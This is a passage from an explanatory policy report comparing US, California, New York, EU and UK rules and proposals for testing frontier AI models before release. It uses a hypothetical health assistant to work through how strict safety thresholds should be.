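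The government has good reason to keep some of this secret. Questions that test a model's skill at hacking could help hackers, and a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them. The heart-attack test also works only if the company has never seen the conversations. But the government could keep its questions secret and still publish which models it tests, what counts as a bad result and what happens after one. Without that information, a buyer can learn almost nothing from an announcement that a model has been through federal review.

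The federal tests would do little to protect the woman with the tight chest in any case, because they measure cyber capabilities. A model could pose no cyber threat and still give dangerous advice about heart attacks.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer has to do four things:

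- Publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
- Publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
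- Send the same office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish information, but it can also make a company's own promises legally binding. If a company's framework commits it to testing every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, it must run that test. If the framework rules out releasing a model that gets a certain result, the company must hold that model back. The company can revise the framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

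A company that promises less can therefore be held to less. The Future of Life Institute found that even the leading American developers' fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions. The attorney general would find it hard to show that a company had broken a vague promise, such as one to "consider" a pause.

Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree about how much it lets the state verify. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is the fullest study. It describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which acting early could lock in bad policies and acting late could expose people to serious harm. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies a role in verifying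 their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify those claims, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The critics are right about routine checks, because SB 53 does not require an outside audit or give officials a regular opportunity to test the model themselves. The state can see whether a company has published its documents and whether they contradict each other or the company's incident reports, and the attorney general can investigate a suspected violation. But if a framework promises four weeks of testing by ten biologists and the company uses three biologists for one week, its published report could look much the same, and the state might never find out unless an employee reported it.

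Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the emergency office that receives the incident reports.

SB 53 seems more useful for gathering evidence for later laws than for testing individual products. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described the law's measures as "evidence-generating transparency". An incident report filed after a release comes too late for the people already harmed, but it can help legislators decide what to test for in future.

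Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of what could go wrong with a health app. The definition covers only the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An app that missed 25 heart attacks a year would never meet that definition, because the deaths would happen in separate incidents.

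### New York

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it will require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

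The legislature originally passed a stronger version, which would have banned large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have required models to meet a safety standard, although a vague one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop the ban and replace much of the bill with rules close to California's.

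Much the same had happened in California. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as that bill's "pared-down successor". An early draft of SB 53 would also have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but the final version only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

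The sponsors of these laws don't think the laws are enough. In September 2026, five legislators from New York, California and Illinois, which has passed a similar law, called on AI developers to agree on a slower pace of development. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) says the agreement should be "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". The legislators expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

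### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for products it classifies as high-risk. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and give technical information to companies that build on them. That technical information would help the maker of the example assistant, which licenses its model from another developer and would otherwise know little about the model's weaknesses.

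The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The law itself, rather than a framework the company wrote, requires the developer to evaluate such a model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

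Most developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. A signatory to its safety chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests each model against that limit and sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The paperwork is substantial. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has sections on qualified testing teams, outside assessors, monitoring after release and who within the company is responsible for each risk.

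Under the code, a signatory should go ahead with a release only if it judges the risks acceptable, but the company sets the criteria and decides whether it has met them. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

The Commission doesn't approve models before release, but it can act afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model and order a recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

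The fines are also much larger than California's. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in turnover, that would be $3 billion. If shipping a month early were worth $10 million to such a company, a 1-in-300 chance of the maximum fine would cancel the gain.

### High-risk products in the European Union

The EU AI Act sets its clearest pre-release test for high-risk products. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and marking exams, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk product until it has shown, through a procedure called a conformity assessment, that the product meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight,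 accuracy and cybersecurity.

For most of the listed purposes, the provider carries out this assessment itself, and nobody outside the company has to approve the result. The provider checks its quality system and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration that the product conforms, and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles in Europe. Authorities can inspect the documents later and order the product off the market, but by then people may have relied on it for months.

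Other products need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised for this work. These include products that already need outside approval, and some biometric systems, such as face recognition, if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. The notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical documents and can ask for more tests. If it isn't satisfied, it refuses the certificate and the provider can't sell the product.

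The AI Act sets no numerical threshold such as 999 in 1,000, even when a notified body does the assessment. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Technical standards should eventually make these terms more precise, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules. A provider that assesses itself can decide that 970 in 1,000 is appropriate, and its customers would have trouble proving otherwise.

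The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply to the listed purposes from 2 December 2027 and to AI in already regulated products from 2 August 2028. For now, no company has to complete a conformity assessment under the AI Act.

The example assistant might still need a certificate, because the EU's older law on medical devices already applies to software. If the app's maker intends it to help people decide about diagnosis or treatment, the app is probably a medical device that needs a certificate from a notified body. If the maker presents it as a source of general health information, it may not need one. Similarly, in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can require clearance for software intended to diagnose or treat disease, and the maker's claims about the product largely determine its intended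 use.

This gap is serious because a quarter of American adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. The woman with the tight chest could ask a certified app and a general chatbot the same question and get the same wrong answer, but only the app would have had to meet any requirements before release.

### The rules compared

No American rule for frontier models requires developers to meet a standard set by someone else. The EU has such a requirement for high-risk products, and China requires chatbots to reach numerical pass marks before launch. Stronger bills and proposals exist in both the United States and Europe but are not yet law.

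| Rule | Who or what it covers | Evidence it asks for | Who sees the evidence | Can an outsider refuse the release? | Maximum penalty | Strongest duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal checks and an external audit of controls | The company's board committee | No | None | To test, by promise only |
| Federal testing framework | Advanced closed models that developers volunteer | The model itself, for up to 30 days | Federal officials | No | None | None |
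| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, model reports and incident reports | The public and state officials | No | $1 million per violation | To publish, and to keep its own promises |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework and incident reports | The public and state officials | No | $1 million, then $3 million | To publish, and to keep its own promises |
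| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports | Mainly the AI Office | No, but the Commission can order a recall | 3% of turnover or €15 million | To test; signatories to the code must also pass their own criteria |
| EU high-risk rules with self-assessment, from December 2027 | Most listed purposes, such as hiring and credit | Technical documents and a signed declaration | The provider, and authorities on request | No, but authorities can withdraw the product | 3% of turnover or €15 million | To pass, with the provider as judge |
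| EU high-risk rules with outside review, from August 2028 for most products | Many medical devices and other regulated products | Technical documents, quality system and tests | A notified body | Yes | 3% of turnover or €15 million | To pass, with an outside judge |

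## Proposals to require proof of safety before release

American law lets companies release frontier models without permission, so in 2026 politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to make developers supply evidence of safety first. Who has to prove their case matters most when there is little evidence either way. Suppose the maker of the example assistant has tested it in only 20 conversations about heart attacks, and it got all of them right. An app that misses 5% of heart attacks would have a 36% chance of doing the same, so the result is very weak evidence of safety. If a regulator had to prove danger, the app would go on sale, whereas requiring the maker to prove safety would keep it off the market and give the maker a reason to run more tests.

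The proposals disagree about who should judge the proof and what should happen when a developer can't supply it.

### An evaluator that cannot block a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a federal law that would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, before public release. CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

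Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published Khan's (2026) provision-by-provision critique of the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan argues that an evaluator that can't withhold permission is not really a gate, and that the deadline makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. If five developers submitted models in the same month and CAISI had the staff to examine three, two would be released unexamined. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

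The blueprint also does not define its central term, "severe risk", although the evaluations, whistleblower protections and company liability all depend on it. Definitions like this can take years. Khan points to a 2022 law that requires companies to report serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents count.

OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did that before CAISI had working tests, California's rules would disappear with nothing ready to replace them.

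Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan describes it as a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In October, however, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would put the burden of proof back on the government. A developer that had run very few tests would be in a strong position in court, because there would be little evidence against its model.

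On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation and argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

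### An industry body with tests of its own

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a US-led standards body test frontier models. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects the brokers and punishes violations. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

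FINRA has power because federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to be a member. A firm that FINRA expels can't carry on its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Without such a law, an AI body could publish a bad result about a company, but the company could then leave. A law requiring membership would also ease the companies' antitrust worries.

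The comparison is also limited because FINRA mostly regulates how firms behave and doesn't approve each investment before a broker sells it. Nor does membership guarantee honesty, since Bernard Madoff's firm was a member while he ran his fraud.

Other leaders and legislators have suggested different outside testers. Elon Musk wants companies to test each other's models, including three or four of the leading Chinese developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would make developers include outside evaluators in their development process. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but can't by themselves change companies' behaviour. She would add common measurements, a way to tell the right people outside the company about failures, and a duty to fix them.

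### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American policy paper from November 2026, would have the government judge whether AI models are safe. The federal standards agency, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

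The idea comes from nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. A laboratory can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench, but it needs sealed rooms and protective suits to work with Ebola. The comparison is imperfect because laboratory staff know which germ they will handle before they choose their precautions. An AI developer often finds out what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after customers start using it.

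Federal examiners would work inside the companies with full access to models and facilities, much as they already do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would notice if a company tested less than it had promised. California's SB 53 gives the state no routine way to check this.

The paper would require independent testing of military and intelligence AI before deployment, and it proposes penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks. It does not specify whether an examiner could stop the release of a model to the public.

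Most of these American proposals cover only catastrophes. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. That definition would also leave out wrong advice about chest pain. Senator Maria Cantwell's six principles address other AI harms as well as catastrophic risks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

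### The House of Commons committee

Britain has an internationally respected testing organisation, the AI Security Institute, but no law on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, explains that this isn't enough because the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The institute therefore has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, and nobody has to act if it disagrees with a company about whether a model is safe.

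The committee lists ten gaps, and four of them match the four parts of a trust standard:

- Threshold: Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- Evidence: developers don't have to supply proof of safety before release.
- Checker: nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
- Consequence: the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a release.

Filling only some of these gaps would achieve little, since a minister who could halt the example assistant but had no evidence about it would have to guess whether to do so.

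The committee thinks the government should decide how much risk society accepts and answer to Parliament for that decision. Most of the American proposals are less clear about who should decide, but the committee leaves the acceptable level of risk to be worked out. It also recommends that developers have a legal duty to prevent harm, and that people have digital rights, with remedies when a company violates them. These measures could apply to an ordinary health app, which no law aimed at catastrophes would cover.

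Britain's leverage is limited because American and Chinese companies develop most of the best models. A British law could keep a chatbot off the British market but could not stop its developer from training it. Such a law would have even less effect on open-weight models, which are hard to control once people have downloaded them. The committee is therefore also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can help secure in 2027.

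### OpenAI's limits and the measure behind them

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI should become. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might need a limit, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

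OpenAI's main measure of progress would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

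In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He concludes that tracking how good the predictor is should show how fast AI is advancing.

Perplexity has an advantage over the thresholds in current law. California and the EU count the computing operations that go into a model, so a developer with a more efficient method can build a more capable model without crossing the threshold. Perplexity would reflect that improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a METR employee making this point in a personal capacity.

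Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of about 5.7, although neither predicts the passage better. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to use the same test passages and keep them out of the training data.

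A larger problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from getting models to reason at length before answering. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would not have blocked any of these gains.

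Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure safeguards. A model that predicts text better won't necessarily send a woman with a tight chest to hospital. Regulators could use perplexity to decide when to ask for proof of safety, but they would need other evidence for the proof itself. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests asking whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

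Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement doesn't give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. According to Faisal, outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of its legal effect today. But publishing the scores gave OpenAI's competitors useful information and the industry a specific measure to argue about.

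| Proposal | What triggers it | What the developer must show | Who judges | If the developer falls short | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Release of one of the most capable models | No set result, only that CAISI has evaluated the model | CAISI | It can still release, but must publish the findings | "Severe risk" |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Release of a frontier model | Results of an outside evaluation | Evaluators, then a court | The government must prove imminent catastrophic risk | Who is qualified to evaluate |
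| Industry body under discussion | Release of an advanced model | Results on the body's tests | The body | Depends on whether a law backs it | Its powers |
| Unsigned hazard-level framework | The model's hazard level | Safeguards that match the level | Resident federal examiners | Penalties for concealing risks | The levels, and any power to stop a public release |
| Commons committee | Release | Evidence of safety | Independent verifiers | The government could restrict or halt the release | How much risk is acceptable |
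| OpenAI's November limits | Reaching a capability threshold | Sufficient safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | The first limit |

### What drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants can teach

Governments have required proof of safety before use for decades, and the proposals borrow heavily from those systems.

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and that it works, usually with trials that compare patients who take it with patients who don't. Congress introduced the safety requirement in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States.

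The agency approves a drug for a particular condition, at a particular dose, in a particular group of patients. This approach would suit the example assistant's symptom advice, which is a single task that doctors know how to judge. It would suit the underlying model much less well, because the same model might also write tax letters, teach algebra and repair software, and nobody could run a trial for every use. Doctors may prescribe a drug for a condition that its approval doesn't cover, but they are trained to make that decision and take responsibility for it. No trained person does this when someone asks a general chatbot about chest pain.

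The Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an airliner, then the factory's ability to build it, then each aircraft. The manufacturer must identify which failures could cause a crash and show, through calculation and testing, that they are extremely unlikely. This works because engineers understand how metal fatigues and how far a wing can bend. Engineers can't work out how an AI model will answer a new question from the billions of numbers inside it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, while an AI company may update its product every few weeks.

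Aviation also shows how approval before release can fail. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate to companies, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for a risk also defines what counts as dangerous. If the companies supply the measurements and help write the tests, the government may end up certifying models against the companies' own standard.

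Licensing regulates the organisation rather than the individual product. The operator of an American nuclear power station needs a licence, and federal inspectors at the site can watch how it runs the plant day to day. This approach suits a product that changes every week. Khan counts only about five frontier developers in the United States, so inspecting them closely would not take a huge bureaucracy. But a licence is weak evidence about any particular product, because a careful company can still release a bad model.

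It may be best to license the developers of general models and test products on the particular jobs people use them for. The example assistant would have to pass the heart-attack test. A general chatbot would have to either pass it too or direct people with symptoms to a doctor.

### The case against a gate

Dean Ball's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues in detail against requiring government approval before release. Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and wrote the piece in June, shortly before joining OpenAI. He takes the catastrophic risks seriously and wants outside checks on AI companies, so his objections deserve more attention than a general complaint about regulation.

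Ball starts with the discretion officials gain when a release needs their approval. He argues that the June executive order on testing was formally voluntary but had become a licensing system within weeks. By his account, the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI was limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. He says nobody, including the officials who gave permission, knew what a company had to do to get it. He expected officials to keep refusing until they had a standard.

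This is a strong argument against an unwritten gate. Supporters of a formal gate can reply that published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would remove much of the discretion. Ball himself wants clear rules, and recalls that even libertarians in the cryptocurrency industry came to prefer them to unpredictable enforcement. The Commons committee says elected politicians should decide how much risk is acceptable and be accountable for it, which at least lets voters remove the people responsible.

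However, clear rules may soon become outdated. Ball thought a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September. Training methods improve so quickly that a capability that needs enormous computing power today will need much less in a year. Future models may also change daily and differ between users, so the model that passed the test might no longer exist. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, replies that governments should adopt the safeguards people agree on now and strengthen them repeatedly.

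A regulator that revises its standards very quickly will find it hard to stay well protected from lobbying. When an American agency changes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and explain its decision. Khan thinks these steps protect the public, because a body that can rewrite its standards freely is always open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology.

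Some requirements go out of date much more slowly than others, which makes this problem easier for the example assistant. The symptoms of a heart attack will be the same next year, so the pass mark of 999 in 1,000 can stay. The testing body only has to write new test conversations, in case the old ones have leaked. A standard for cyberattacks would need far more revision, because both the attacks and the defences keep changing.

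Delay also costs developers money. Ball says they recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before rivals catch up, and each week of waiting shortens that period. When Anthropic postponed its next model in November, Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Delay hurts users too if the new product is better than the old one.

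Suppose 500 users a year ask the example assistant about a real heart attack. A good update would reduce the number it misses from 25 a year to 5, and a bad update would raise it from 5 to 25. Delaying a good update for three months of testing would mean 5 more missed heart attacks. Testing a bad update would prevent 20, assuming that the test catches the fault and that otherwise nobody would have noticed it for a year. A three-month test therefore prevents more misses than it causes only if more than 20% of updates are bad. For a one-week test, the threshold is about 2%. A regulator that wants to require strict testing before release should spend heavily on making the tests fast.

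Ball also argues that developers need real users to learn what good safeguards look like, because nobody can think of every problem in advance. A gate could allow for this by approving a limited release first. The example assistant might start with a few thousand patients whose doctors see every answer. This works for faults that harm one person at a time but is a poor way to learn about the largest risks. Khan points out that publishing a finding doesn't stop a dangerous release and liability doesn't undo a catastrophe.

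Requiring proof of safety before release may also protect established companies from competition. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it is about to compete with the leaders. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), replies that the rules should apply only to a few well-funded laboratories, and that public standards would reduce concentrated power because those laboratories now largely set their own rules. Khan answers that the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and the blueprint specifies neither. Public funding for the tests, or fees that rise with revenue, would protect small companies better than a promise to exempt them.

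Ball also worries that if the government lets only a hundred large companies use the best models, people who are already powerful will get the benefits first. A firm deadline for each evaluation would limit this head start, which is a good argument for some deadline, even if not for OpenAI's automatic permission.

Ball proposes government-licensed private auditors instead of government approval before release. The auditors would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and how it governs the use of AI in its own research. The government could make certification compulsory. If it didn't, a company without a certificate might still lose government contracts, insurance and large customers. Private auditors could pay experts more than the government can, and might be easier for foreign regulators to trust.

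He accepts the criticism that the auditors would at first hold companies only to rules that the companies wrote. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write excellent rules, and that the leading developers are best placed to try. That may be true of the risks from AI that improves itself, but it is much less true of advice about chest pain, since emergency doctors already know what good advice is.

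## How high to set the threshold

Emergency doctors can tell an app's maker what good advice about chest pain is, but that doesn't settle how often the app may give bad advice. The heart-attack clause for the example assistant allows one mistake in 1,000, but that number was only an illustration. Whether it is strict enough depends on how many people use the app, how much harm each mistake does and what users would have done without the app.

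### Four ways to write a threshold

A standard can limit the risk itself, for example to one missed heart attack for every 1,000 that users describe. This is the clearest kind of standard because it states the harm people care about. But confirming that a product meets a very low limit takes an enormous number of test conversations, and the choice of unit can make a bad product look good. Suppose users describe 500 heart attacks a year in 10 million conversations. An app that missed half of them would be dangerous, but its maker could truthfully advertise one missed heart attack per 40,000 conversations.

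A comparison with a human professional is easier to explain, but it depends on which professional. A cardiologist with the patient in the room will catch more than a family doctor on the phone, and many users wouldn't have seen either. Requiring the app to match a doctor could keep a useful product off the market if the alternative is a web search. But requiring it only to beat a web search could lead to deaths if people use it instead of going to a doctor. An app's blind spot also affects every user at once, while a doctor's affects only her own patients.

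Companies often compare a new version with the previous one, which allows a slow decline. If each update may have a miss rate up to 10% higher than the last, because so small a difference is hard to detect, 12 updates could triple the miss rate without any of them failing the test. Comparing every update with the same fixed version would prevent this.

Most frontier safety frameworks require safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. A company might promise to filter a model's answers and protect the model from theft once it could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Somebody must still decide how good the safeguards have to be, as with OpenAI's perplexity limits. A capability threshold also suits only dangers that grow with capability. The example assistant is more likely to miss a heart attack if its model is weak, so a capability threshold would not require safeguards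 for the worst health apps.

The heart-attack clause sets a pass mark on a test, which is the easiest kind of threshold to enforce, but the test may not resemble real use. If the doctors write 1,000 textbook cases, an app could get 999 right and still miss the patients whose heart attacks feel like indigestion.

### The arithmetic of scale

For any of these thresholds, the expected number of harms is

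harms = failures per use × number of uses

A chatbot that gives a harmful answer in only one of every million conversations would still give 100 harmful answers a day, or 36,500 a year, if it had 100 million conversations a day.

The heart-attack clause looks strict for a small app and less so for a big one. If 500 of the example assistant's million users describe a heart attack each year, a miss rate of one in 1,000 means it misses one every two years. With 100 million users, it would miss 50 a year.

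For ordinary faults, limiting the rate of misses is fairer than capping each app's total. At the same rate, each user faces the same risk whether the app is large or small, so having more users doesn't by itself justify a stricter limit. With a cap on the total, ten small apps could together miss ten times as many heart attacks as one large app with as many users as all ten combined.

The size of an app's user base matters more when one fault can hurt every user at once. If a bad update doubles the miss rate of an app with a million users, it causes about one extra miss in two years, and the maker has time to find the fault. The same fault in an app with 100 million users causes about one extra miss a week. A regulator could reasonably apply the same limit to both apps and require the larger one's maker to release updates more gradually.

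### How aviation sets its limits

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe set stricter limits for worse failures. For large aircraft, a failure that significantly adds to the crew's workload should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. For one that could seriously injure or kill a few people, the limit is about once in 10 million hours. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen no more than about once in a billion hours, and no single broken part may be able to cause it.

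Regulators reached one in a billion per flight hour by working backwards from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened roughly once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gives one in 10 million. Regulators then assumed that about 100 different failures could each destroy an aircraft, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

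The same division matters for a health app, because heart attacks are only one of the emergencies it could miss. If there are 20 such emergencies, including strokes and severe infections, and users describe 500 cases of each a year, a limit of one miss in 1,000 cases for each emergency would allow 10 misses a year in total. A regulator that wanted no more than one would need to set each limit at one in 10,000.

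Aircraft makers can reach such low numbers partly because they combine separate systems. If each of two systems fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. An app's maker could similarly add an emergency filter to a model. If each misses one heart attack in 100 and the misses are independent, the two together miss one in 10,000. But both could miss a heart attack when the symptoms are nausea and an aching back. If the filter misses half of the cases that the model misses, the combination misses one in 200, only half as many as the model alone.

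### Separate limits for advice and payments

The example assistant can also pay the wrong clinic, pay twice or book something the user didn't ask for. These mistakes are much less serious than a missed heart attack, but the assistant has many more chances to make them.

One way to set the two limits is to allow each kind of mistake to do the same total harm. US agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose one missed heart attack in ten leads to a death that prompt care would have prevented. At $10 million a death, the average miss costs $1 million. Suppose also that a mistaken payment costs $100 on average, counting the user's time, and that a million users make 2 million payments a year.

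| | Missed heart attack | Mistaken payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to fail each year | 500 | 2,000,000 |
| Average harm of one failure | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Harm allowed each year | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Failures allowed each year | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 |

In this example, a missed heart attack is 10,000 times as harmful as a mistaken payment, but the limit is only 2.5 times as strict because the app handles 4,000 payments for every heart attack.

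Any pair of limits treats some amount of one harm as being as bad as some amount of the other. Stating those amounts at least lets people argue about them, including people who object to valuing a life this way.

A limit of one in 400 is also too generous if the maker can easily do better. If a confirmation screen would catch nine mistakes in ten, the standard should require the screen and lower the limit to one in 4,000. British safety law similarly requires employers to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

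Averages can also hide ruinous mistakes. Five thousand mistakes of $100 cost the same in total as 25 mistakes of $20,000, but a single $20,000 mistake could bankrupt someone. Large payments need their own stricter limit, or a spending cap that rules them out.

The regulator should score advice and payments separately. If the app had a single budget of $1 million for both and its maker halved the number of mistaken payments, the app could miss 50% more heart attacks and still pass.

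### China's pass marks

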